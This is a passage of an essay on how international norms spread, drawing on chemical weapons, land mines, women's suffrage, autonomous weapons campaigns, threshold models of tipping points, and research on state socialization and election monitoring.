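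Luck also played a part. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare services in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This frightened the public so much that it revived the demand for a ban. At the Washington Conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for complete prohibition against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee, but he would have settled for ordinary restrictions if other delegations had resisted. Armies did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and people later cited this as an argument against using it. When American senators discussed Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, one argument was that even Hitler had not used such weapons.

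Price makes a good case that the cruelty of gas was not enough on its own to get it prohibited. How much the link to poison contributed is harder to tell, because the false alarms, the accidents of diplomacy and the years of non-use also favoured the prohibition. The prohibition has also needed defenders. After the large gas attack in Syria in August 2013, Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, thought the taboo was growing stronger, partly because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility. The stigma was strong enough to produce those denials, but it did not prevent further gas attacks in Syria.

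### Whether content decides

Keck and Sikkink give more weight to what a norm is about. They argue that two kinds of norm spread especially well between cultures: those that protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, and those that demand legal equality of opportunity. The first kind spreads best when the causal chain between act and harm is short. A torturer harms the victim directly, and anyone can see whom to blame. A lender's conditions may lead to children's deaths, but only after a government has cut its budget and clinics have closed, and each party can blame another.

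Finnemore and Sikkink think this could explain why temperance failed where the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded. They also suggest that norms against smoking and drinking became more powerful when people learned about second-hand smoke and alcohol's effects on the fetus. This is better evidence for the hypothesis, because cigarettes and alcohol had not changed, but the public had learned that they had innocent victims.

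Chemical weapons fit the hypothesis less well. Bombing a city harms innocent people through an equally short causal chain, yet states have restricted how armies may use bombs without outlawing them. The American general Amos Fries proposed treating gas the same way. But Price himself thinks the supposed threat to civilians was critical to the legal bans, so content still played some part. He thinks the fear lasted partly because few civilians had been gassed in the First World War, so people never got used to gas as they did to bombing.

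Other cases offer mixed evidence. The ban on blinding lasers protects soldiers, who are not innocent bystanders, though the injury is bodily and its cause obvious. The campaign against circumcising infant boys concerned a physical act on people who cannot consent, yet the gatekeepers turned it down. A norm's content seems to determine whether it has a good chance of succeeding, but it doesn't guarantee success.

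Keck and Sikkink's book describes a campaign by Protestant missionaries in 1920s Kenya against the cutting of Kikuyu girls. The bodily harm was as direct as in later campaigns, and by 1929 missionaries were already calling the practice "sexual mutilation". The campaign failed. Many Kikuyu saw it as one more attack by the colonizers who had taken their land, and the practice became a test of loyalty to their people. When campaigners took up the word "mutilation" again decades later, African women's groups were among those leading opposition to the practice, and they could appeal to human rights law.

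### Localization

The Kenyan failure suggests that it matters who connects a new norm to an old one. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya criticized research that portrayed Western campaigners as teachers and everyone else as pupils who either learned or resisted. He argued that local leaders often rebuild a foreign norm to fit beliefs they already hold, a process he called localization. They may discard parts of the norm and use the rest to strengthen their own institutions. Localization can include framing and grafting, but it goes further because it changes the foreign norm.

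Acharya's evidence came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Around 1990, several outside governments proposed a security organization for Asia modelled on the one that had brought the Cold War blocs together in Europe. ASEAN's members were wary of a formal European scheme that might sideline their association. Regional policy institutes adapted the idea to ASEAN's habits of informal consultation and consensus, and the ASEAN Regional Forum began meeting in 1994.

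A Thai proposal of 1998 fared worse. It would have let ASEAN members openly discuss one another's internal affairs when these affected their neighbours, but most members refused because they still valued the rule against interference and thought the proposal would do little to strengthen the association. Acharya concluded that localization is most likely when respected local people promote the norm and when it can strengthen existing institutions without displacing a rule that people still value. However, a norm adapted this closely to local beliefs may require little of those who adopt it, and critics have long dismissed the Regional Forum as a talking shop.

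### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took its main legal argument from the successful campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions. Those campaigns had invoked the principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants. The new campaign argued that autonomous weapons were unlawful because a machine could not do this. Rosert and Sauer criticize this argument in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* because it implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can tell civilians from combatants.

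The two scholars have also compared the campaign with those against land mines and blinding lasers. The laser campaign shows that states can ban a weapon before it has claimed many victims. The ICRC held four meetings of experts on the medical, legal and other effects of the weapon between 1989 and 1991, and states banned it in 1995, before armies widely used it. But everyone can imagine losing their sight, while autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury and may look the same in a photograph as remotely operated weapons.

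Rosert and Sauer thought the phrase "killer robots" was memorable and attracted journalists, but that it sounded like science fiction and let opponents call the discussion premature. They also thought it was a mistake to treat autonomous weapons as a category like land mines, since autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. They considered human dignity the strongest frame, because letting a machine decide whom to kill treats people as objects, however accurately it aims. They recommended that campaigners ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control rather than a ban on a type of weapon.

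The argument from dignity has a great advantage over the argument from distinction because it does not depend on the limits of the technology. But a sceptic may ask why it is more dignified to die from an artillery shell that a human fired at a map reference. The idea of human control is also less vivid than a severed limb or a blinded soldier, and states can support it while disagreeing about how much control they mean.

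The campaign also followed its predecessors into negotiations in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members traditionally decide by consensus. The campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the killer robots campaign stayed through two cycles of conferences lasting ten years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving while few influential states supported the campaign, and suggested pressing for majority votes instead.

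On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The campaign has put the subject on the agenda, but it has not yet secured a treaty like those obtained by the campaigns it copied.

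### What a new norm inherits

Rosert and Sauer's objection applies to more than robots, because grafting a new norm onto an older rule can carry over the rule's exceptions along with its authority. Governments defined the forbidden chemical weapons by their toxic effects, so napalm, which burns its victims, fell outside the definition. The United States used defoliants and riot-control agents in Vietnam and maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

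Older rules may also exclude people. The 1899 gas declaration applied only in wars among the states that had joined it, and helping to regulate warfare was then a mark of a "civilized" nation. This link to civilized status made it harder for European powers to gas one another, but Price and Tannenwald argue that it also weakened the taboo elsewhere. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be called civilized. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, used the same language in 1988 to defend his country's use of gas, telling his audience that they lived "on a civilized continent" and saw these things differently.

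Tying a new norm to an older one can also bring it the older norm's opponents. Presenting genital cutting as a violation of women's rights gave campaigners the support of human rights law, but in some countries people routinely describe women's rights as a tool of Western cultural imperialism. When governments began to group chemical weapons with nuclear ones as "weapons of mass destruction", the label made gas seem even less acceptable, but it also drew the ban on gas into the dispute over who may have nuclear weapons. Several Arab states refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal. For the most part they did not defend using chemical weapons, but they objected to giving up their own under those conditions.

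## How many adopters, and which, set off a cascade

The Arab states that refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention made their decision depend on what Israel did. Governments often wait like this to see who else adopts a new norm. When many of them are waiting for one another, a few more adoptions can lead a large number to follow.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. They also proposed that some states, which they called critical, matter more than others. A state can be critical because the norm would fail to achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines, for example, could not have been critical to banning them in this sense. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing. In their view, a norm needs the support of some critical states, but not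 all.

Finnemore and Sikkink called both hypotheses tentative. Statistical studies had found that the adoption of some norms suddenly speeds up, but nobody had explained why or shown how to predict when it would happen. The one-third figure is only a rough minimum, so a norm could pass it and still stall. Finnemore and Sikkink supported the figure with two cases, women's suffrage and land mines.

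### Women's suffrage

Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when women gained the vote in 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. As the century went on, politics and organizations within each country had less influence on the timing, and international links had more.

The study put the threshold in 1930. According to Finnemore and Sikkink's account of it, no country had given women the vote before then without strong pressure from suffrage groups at home. Afterwards, governments did so even without such pressure. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, about a third of all states at the time, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years.

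Finnemore and Sikkink count from 1848, when women's rights campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, so by their reckoning the first twenty adoptions of women's suffrage took more than eighty years. This exaggerates how much adoption later sped up, since no country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Counting from then, the pace still rose markedly, from roughly one country every two years to more than two a year.

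The cause is harder to identify. The Second World War fell in the middle of those twenty years, and France, Italy and Japan gave women the vote in 1944 or 1945, as their old regimes collapsed. Newly independent countries such as India were writing their first constitutions and had no old electoral law to defend. These countries might have acted when they did even without a tipping point. A supporter of the theory could reply that they all made the same choice because votes for women had by then become part of what it meant to be a modern state.

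The fraction also depends on which countries are counted. Twenty is a third of the sixty or so states of 1930, but only 15% of the 133 countries in the study, many of which were still colonies then. Dates of adoption are uncertain too, because governments often extended the vote in steps. Britain let some women over 30 vote in 1918 but did not give women the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

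Finnemore and Sikkink think that in most cases states must write a norm into international rules or organizations before it can reach a tipping point, because doing so defines what counts as a violation. Women's suffrage was an exception. The first intergovernmental body for women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, began in 1928 and covered only the Americas, yet suffrage spread in much the same way elsewhere.

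Women's suffrage offers little evidence about critical states. Finnish women could vote whether or not French women could, so no single country's refusal could defeat the norm's purpose.

### The campaign against land mines

An army that refuses to give up its land mines can go on maiming people however many other armies give theirs up. Six non-governmental organizations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its supporters first sought a ban through consensus talks under the UN convention on conventional weapons. When the convention's members finished revising their rules on mines in May 1996, they had agreed on new restrictions, such as a requirement that mines be detectable, but not on a ban.

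Canada then offered another route. In October 1996 it held a conference in Ottawa, where fifty governments declared their support for a ban. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. The invitation surprised even some governments that wanted a ban, and it gave the campaign a deadline. Austria drafted a text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

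Finnemore and Sikkink count sixty states, about a third of the total, as supporting the ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which both produced mines, came to support it in the middle of the year. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other states, especially in Africa. By the end of June, 97 governments had endorsed a declaration in Brussels that they aimed to sign a treaty by December. The United States had earlier backed the idea of a ban, but at the September talks it asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other delegations refused and adopted the treaty without American support. According to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, the campaign and its co-chair, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

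Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" the landmine treaty in December 1997, when states were signing it. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists 121 signatures on 3 and 4 December and two more, from Kenya and Zambia, later that month. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it in December. CMAC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, from Cambodia's mine clearance agency, gives the more usual figure of 122 signatures.

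The error matters because a signature mainly announces an intention, while ratification commits a state in law. According to the dates in Verdragenbank, it took until early 1999 for a third of the world's states to ratify or otherwise join, and the pace then fell, from 55 states in 1998 to 32 in 1999 and 19 in 2000. This does not disprove the cascade, since parliaments take time and most of these states had already decided when they signed. But Finnemore and Sikkink counted changes in the law for suffrage and expressions of support for the mine ban, and there is no obvious reason why the same fraction should apply to both. In a footnote, they suggest that a treaty's entry into force could indicate that a norm has reached critical mass. The mine treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, about a fifth of all states.

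The case also cannot show whether the number of adopters or the backing of critical states set off the cascade, because Britain and France changed position at about the time that support reached a third of states. Both did so soon after elections brought new parties to power, Labour in Britain in May and the Socialists in France in June, so pressure from other governments was at most part of the reason.

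The states that stayed out are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. They included Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States, which all had large stocks of mines. These look like critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's own definition, yet more than 120 governments signed without them. Finnemore and Sikkink allowed for this by writing that critical states need not be unanimous. But unless the hypothesis specifies how many critical states are enough, almost any outcome will fit it.

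### Why the same number can succeed or fail

The fraction of adopters needed to set off a cascade probably differs from norm to norm, and a model of how riots start helps to explain why. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will. At that point, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining. Someone with a threshold of zero will break the first window alone, while a cautious person may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined in.

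The same reasoning applies to ten states deciding whether to adopt a norm. Suppose each has a different threshold, from 0 to 9, for how many others must adopt before it does. The state with threshold 0 adopts on its own. One adopter is enough for the state with threshold 1, two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have adopted.

If one state becomes slightly more cautious and its threshold rises from 3 to 4, the first three states still adopt. The others each need at least four adopters before they will join, so the norm stops there. The average threshold barely changes, from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to three.

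| Thresholds of the ten states | Total adopters after each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Steady growth to ten |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | Stops at three |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | Slow start, then a rush |

Only the last row looks like a norm cascade. It has a tipping point at three adopters because seven states happen to have a threshold of three. In all three rows the norm reaches three adopters out of ten, close to a third, but what happens next depends on the thresholds of the states that have not yet adopted.

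In Granovetter's model, *r*(*t*) is the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what the group ends up doing. In his example, two crowds of a hundred differ by a single person. One crowd riots, and newspapers would describe a mob of radicals. In the other, one man breaks a window, and the papers would describe a troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens. Similarly, governments may have been almost as willing to adopt a norm that stalled as one that succeeded.

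### When some states count for more

So far each state has counted as one. If the third state to adopt in the case that stopped at three is so widely admired that the others count it as three, the total becomes five. That satisfies the two states with a threshold of 4 and the one with a threshold of 5, which brings the total to eight, and the remaining four then follow. Someone who only counted states would have seen three adopters in both cases and could not have told which norm was about to spread.

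The admired state also has to adopt early. If the state that counts as three is the most reluctant one, with a threshold of 9, the norm still stops at three adopters because that state never joins.

A state's adoption of a norm can matter because other states follow its lead or because the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. If nine states out of ten ban land mines and the tenth makes most of them, the cascade is nearly complete but has done little for the people at risk. South Africa's support for the mine ban mattered largely because of its influence on other states, while Britain and France also had mines to give up. Simply counting adopters could mislead even more for frontier AI, which few countries can build.

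### Tipping points in the laboratory

Researchers can't rerun history with one adopter fewer, but they can vary the number of adopters in experiments with small groups. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name.

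The researchers then added people instructed to push a different name. In five groups, these committed members made up at most 21% of the total, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name. In the other five groups, they made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the remaining members switched every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

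Earlier estimates of the necessary minority ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola and colleagues stress that their own figure of 25% is not universal. In their model, it depends partly on how many past encounters people consider when choosing a name. The more they consider, the larger the minority must be, although it stays well below half.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a choice that had more at stake than what to call a face in a picture, and was closer to a harmful norm that people would like to escape. Their 1,020 participants, students at the University of California, San Diego, played in 54 "societies", most of them with 20 members. In each period, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random,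 they began to earn more from green. If a pair chose different colours, each member paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society were choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

In this game, the tipping threshold is the share of people choosing green at which a person is better off switching to green, even if they don't expect to influence anyone else. It equals 0.5 − 0.5(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. The threshold is 43% if *b* is 14% of *p*, and 30% if *b* is 40% of *p*.

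All six societies with a threshold of 43% kept choosing blue, even though everyone eventually preferred green and knew in advance that preferences would shift that way. All six with a threshold of 30% switched to green, as did five of the six with a threshold of 23%. In six more societies, the members set the penalty themselves, and they set it so high that only one society switched. The researchers' model predicted the outcome correctly in 23 of these 24 societies.

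In the model, the chance of change drops sharply once the threshold rises above 35%, because too few people are then willing to go first. Despite the similar number, this is not evidence for Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third hypothesis, which concerns the share of adopters at which the rest begin to follow.

Andreoni and colleagues also tried several ways of helping societies with the 43% threshold:

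- A poll on which colour members preferred led five of six societies to switch.
- Information about how preferences had changed in other societies led four of six to switch.
- A reward for the people who had longest chosen the colour that eventually won led three of six to switch. It encouraged more people to go first, but gave the next most willing group no extra reason to follow.
- Instant information about what others were choosing led only one of six to switch, apparently because it showed would-be pioneers how few people had joined them.

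Of these, the poll has the clearest parallel in diplomacy. A government risks little by casting a non-binding vote at the United Nations, but the result shows each government how many others would welcome a change. The experiment also lends some support to the idea that norm entrepreneurs act from commitment. Most of the people who went first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, even in societies where the change succeeded.

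### When there is no tipping point

The participants in these experiments had strong reasons to match one another. *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) uses mathematical models and simulations to examine what happens when people also disagree about the practice itself. Its main example is the cutting of girls' genitals.

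If all families were alike and wanted to do what most others do, because their children will marry into those families, there would be a single tipping point. Once campaigners had persuaded more than that share of families, the rest would follow. But some families worry about the danger to health, while others believe that cutting makes girls morally upright, so they differ in how many others must stop before they will. Depending on how these thresholds are spread, there may be no tipping point, even if every family would follow a large enough majority.

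Efferson and colleagues conclude from the models that starting with the people most open to change, as campaigners often do, is probably the worst way to set off a cascade. Those people might have followed anyway, and social pressure then has to win over the most stubborn. Persuading the most resistant people first would work better if they would listen, but in a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to change their minds. Efferson and colleagues therefore favour targeting a random sample.

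The mine campaign had the same problem. Its supporters failed in the consensus forum, where they had to persuade the most resistant governments. They then gathered willing governments in Ottawa and got a treaty, but the signatories' example has not been enough to bring in the United States, Russia or China.

Group identity can also block change, as it did among the Kikuyu in the 1920s. When a council of male leaders in Kenya's Meru district banned genital cutting in 1956, thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut one another with razor blades. In the models, when people want to differ from a rival group, the population can split into two camps with opposite practices. Persuading one camp then makes the other hold more firmly to its own practice.

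Field evidence also counts against a simple tipping point for female genital cutting. If families mainly tried to match one another, nearly all or almost none should support the practice. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* (2025) reports data from an Arsi Oromo community that cast doubt on this account. Campaigns that rely on the tipping point idea, by getting communities to declare publicly that they are giving up cutting, have had mixed success.

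### From people to states

The general logic of these models should apply to states too, since it requires only that a government's decision depend partly on how many others have already acted, which is plainly true of many treaties. Some norms should therefore spread suddenly while others stall just short of that point, and it should matter a good deal which states adopt early.

The percentages may not apply to governments. Centola and colleagues' participants had equal power and did not know how large their group was. There are fewer than 200 governments, and each pays particular attention to certain allies and rivals. The committed minority in the experiment also never wavered, whereas a government that champions a norm may lose the next election. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves say it is difficult to generalize to states from research on individuals' need for esteem, one of the motives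 they propose for late adopters.

Incentives may also differ. In both experiments, people gained by doing what others did. A state deciding whether to give up a weapon may instead gain by keeping it after its rivals have given theirs up. Each new adopter would then make holding out more tempting, and the threshold model would no longer apply. Votes for women never raised this problem. Land mines probably raised it only mildly in 1997, when most signatories did not expect to need them. Five countries that border Russia have since judged the risk differently, and announced in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty.

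## Why states follow once others have adopted

Governments often adopt norms they once opposed, even when they could gain by holding out. This sometimes happens within a few years and with little demand from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute it to socialization, the pressure that turns norm breakers into norm followers. They thought "contagion", a comparison other researchers had used, was too passive a term because somebody is usually working to spread the norm.

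### Who applies the pressure

States that have adopted a norm can praise those that follow and censure those that don't, and they can back their words with aid or sanctions. International organizations and networks of campaigners press governments to ratify treaties and pass laws, then monitor whether they comply. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the ICRC helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, collected information about violations, and published it to put pressure on the violators.

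Written rules also make sanctions easier to organize. Finnemore and Sikkink say the rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions and inspections against Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had just lost a war, so its case is weak evidence of what censure can achieve on its own.

Finnemore and Sikkink think censure can work because governments see themselves as members of an international society. Once enough states have adopted a norm, people come to expect it of any state, or of a narrower group such as liberal or European states. A government that refuses then fails in a role it claims for itself. Finnemore and Sikkink propose three motives for giving way: legitimation, conformity and esteem.

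### Legitimation, conformity and esteem

Legitimation means gaining acceptance as a rightful government. A state with a bad reputation abroad loses trust and credibility, but Finnemore and Sikkink emphasize the effect at home more. Citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with others and by hearing what other countries think of it. If this motivates governments to adopt international norms, they should be most eager to do so when their hold on power is in doubt. The Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista fits this prediction. Hyde (2011) recounts in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* that he tried to invite foreign observers to an election in 1958, when Fidel Castro's rebels were threatening his rule. But he was also losing American support, so he may have cared more about Washington's opinion than his own citizens'.

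The motive for conformity is the wish to belong. In some psychology experiments, people have made plainly false statements to avoid disagreeing with a group. A government with this motive would probably pay more attention to how many of its peers have adopted the norm than to the norm's merits or its own security in office.

Esteem can motivate leaders to follow norms because they want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. Campaigners appeal to this motive when they hold a leader personally responsible for abuses or point out that the leader's actions do not match his words. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states unsure of their international standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. They cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it was less secure in its role as a political leader.

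The comparison helps to separate the motives. Based on legitimation and conformity alone, we would expect the two governments to behave similarly, because neither feared being overthrown and both belonged to the same group of rich democracies. But Germany was receiving far more refugees, which gave it a practical reason for caution.

Established democracies offer a better test of conformity. Countries such as France, Switzerland and the United States began inviting foreign election observers in the 2000s, although hardly anyone doubted that they were democracies and no aid depended on the invitations. In 2010 an Austrian election official called such visits "a routine act". Hyde thinks these governments may also have been responding to the complaint that promoting democracy abroad was a form of Western imperialism. That motive would be closer to esteem than to conformity.

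Governments also have to do more to satisfy some of these motives than others. A government that wants approval need only appear to follow the norm, but a leader who wants to keep his self-respect has a reason to follow it even when nobody is watching.

### Coercion, competition, learning and imitation

Governments may also adopt the same policy one after another without any of these motives. Hyde cites four processes, including emulation, that Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett identified in research on how policies spread.

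| Process | Why a government follows | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A powerful state, lender or donor demands it | Adoption is highest among dependent states and falls off when the demand ends |
| Competition | Rivals that have adopted may win its trade or investment | Governments follow their closest economic competitors |
| Learning | Experience elsewhere suggests that the policy works | Adoption rises after good results and slows after bad ones |
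| Imitation | Respected states have adopted it | Governments copy the policy without evidence that it suits them |

Investment treaties, in which a government promises to protect another country's investors, seem to have spread largely through competition. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons found that developing countries were more likely to sign them after their competitors for foreign capital had done so.

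Sociologists of the "world society" school are the strongest advocates of imitation as an explanation. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) describes the school's central claim, that organizations copy accepted models whether or not the models are useful to them. States therefore come to resemble one another in their laws and formal structures, but their practices may hardly change, a gap these sociologists call decoupling.

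The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks objected that international lawyers thought almost entirely in terms of coercion and persuasion. *How to Influence States* (2004) added a third mechanism, acculturation, in which governments take on the behaviour of the states around them. Persuasion changes people's minds about whether a rule is right, but under acculturation a government may adopt the rule because of its relationship with the group, without being convinced. The term therefore covers conformity and much of what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by legitimation and esteem. Their later book, *Socializing States*, replaced "coercion" with "material inducement", which includes rewards as well as threats.

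The distinction affects how to design a treaty. If a treaty works by offering benefits to members, it makes sense to keep out states with bad records until they reform. If it works by acculturation, keeping them out cuts them off from the states that might influence them. One objection is that a state admitted on easy terms will copy the others' promises without changing its behavior. *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (Goodman and Jinks 2008) addresses this objection and acknowledges that some of the evidence for acculturation is also evidence of persistent decoupling of promises from practice.

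### When persuasion works

Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, asked when governments comply because someone has changed their officials' minds, and when the officials are only calculating. Drawing on social psychology, he proposed that persuasion is more likely to succeed when:

- the listener faces a new and uncertain situation
- the listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message
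- the persuader has authority in a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join
- the persuader argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands
- the two meet in private, away from political pressure

He then studied how Germany and Ukraine responded in the 1990s when the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organization, promoted more inclusive citizenship and stronger rights for minorities. He interviewed 85 people, some twice, and asked them to rank coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion by how well each described their dealings with others. He compared their answers with press reports and confidential documents.

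Germany's 1913 citizenship law was based on descent. Foreigners who wanted to become German generally had to give up their old citizenship, which many were unwilling to do. Churches, trade unions and citizens' groups campaigned for dual citizenship, and activists in Berlin collected more than a million signatures. Most of the campaigners already wanted reform and used the European norms as an extra argument. The leader of a Turkish immigrant group was thrilled when Checkel showed him the draft European treaty, because it supported his case. Older politicians hardly changed their views, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in the autumn of 1997. A new government liberalized the law in 1999, but Checkel credits the change of government, a younger generation of politicians and lobbying at home more than the European norms.

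Ukraine had just become independent, and few of its officials had firm views about who should count as Ukrainian. Petro Chaliy, who ran the citizenship department in the president's office, had been an academic lawyer. A commission under the deputy foreign minister, Boris Tarasyuk, met privately over two years and sought advice from abroad. Ukraine adopted an inclusive definition of citizenship and a liberal law on minorities with hardly any public campaign. Most of the participants Checkel asked described their discussions as persuasion, and Chaliy gave a similar account in his own articles.

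Ukraine may instead have agreed because it wanted Western friends to balance Russia. Checkel replies that most of the persuasion took place in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukraine was still debating neutrality and before a new president turned towards the West. This only partly answers the objection, because the government had created Tarasyuk's commission in June 1993 to deal with Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, so the officials knew from the start that there was a reward for agreeing. They also had some reason to tell an interviewer that good arguments had won them over. Checkel calls the two cases "plausibility probes" and accepts that they can't show which of his five conditions mattered.

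Even if the officials were sincerely persuaded, Ukraine's compliance did not last. By the late 1990s it was in trouble with the Council of Europe over the citizenship of Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language and the death penalty. Checkel thinks this happened because the officials had neglected to set up the bureaucracy needed to carry out the new laws, not because they had changed their minds. In such a centralized state, hardly anyone outside the government could make them do it. The officials had been easier to persuade in private, but this also left the reform with few defenders.

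### Empty promises on human rights

Governments can join many human rights treaties without complying with them. Guatemala had ratified all six of the main United Nations human rights treaties by 1992, but abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that states with very bad records ratified at rates similar to those with good ones. They think ratification gave repressive governments an easy way to look respectable.

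Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested whether states that had ratified more of the six treaties treated their citizens better, using data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state every year from 1 (the whole population lived under state terror) to 5 (political imprisonment and torture were rare), using reports by the US State Department and, where necessary, Amnesty International. Their statistical model controlled for each state's previous record, wealth, trade, population and level of democracy. It also included the number of international non-governmental organizations to which the state's citizens belonged, as a measure of links to campaigners abroad.

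States that had ratified more human rights treaties tended to have slightly worse human rights records than otherwise similar states. The treaties provided no way to punish violators, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui suggest that some governments ratified them to deflect further criticism. States with more ties to international organizations tended to have better records. They conclude that even empty promises were useful, because campaigners could hold governments to them.

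The evidence that treaties did no good is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. When the researchers controlled for differences between years, the negative link with treaties was no longer statistically significant, while the link with international organizations remained. They also could not tell whether ratification made repression worse or whether treaties failed to stop governments that were already becoming more violent.

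Another possibility is that the reports became stricter. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked the reports on torture for a random sample of 15 states and found no systematic increase in coverage after ratification, but this check could not rule out a gradual tightening of standards for all states. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that standards had tightened in this way, as monitors got better information and classed more acts as abuses. After correcting for this change, he found that human rights practices had improved, and that states that ratified the convention against torture tended to treat their people better.

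Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where citizens had both a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of success. Together, these studies make it unlikely that ratification usually makes matters worse, but they give little reason to treat it as proof of reform.

### Why governments that cheat invite observers

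Inviting election observers is riskier for a government than ratifying a treaty, because observers may catch it cheating and say so publicly. Yet even leaders such as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia sought reputable observers. By 2006, foreigners were observing more than 80% of the world's national elections.

Hyde calls leaders who hold elections but are willing to rig them "pseudo-democrats". She compares their position with the market for used cars, where buyers can't easily tell a good car from a bad one. As Western governments began to favour democracies, leaders who meant to hold honest elections invited observers as one way to prove it. Pseudo-democrats then copied them to get the same rewards. Once nearly every plausible democracy invited observers, refusing them looked like an admission of fraud. After Iran's disputed election of 2009, for example,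 Barack Obama and other foreign politicians cited the absence of observers as a reason to doubt the result.

Hyde collected data on 1,759 elections in 157 countries between 1960 and 2006. For the years from 1991 to 2005, she estimated how various circumstances affected the chance that observers would attend. For a typical election in that period, the chance was 27%.

| Circumstance | Change in the chance of observation |
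|---|---|
| Observers had attended an earlier election in the country | Up 62 percentage points |
| The government's commitment to democracy was uncertain | Up 43 points |
| Opposition parties could compete | Up 18 points |
| The country was an established democracy | Down 20 points |
| Democracy programmes made up a larger share of its foreign aid (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) | Up 4 points |

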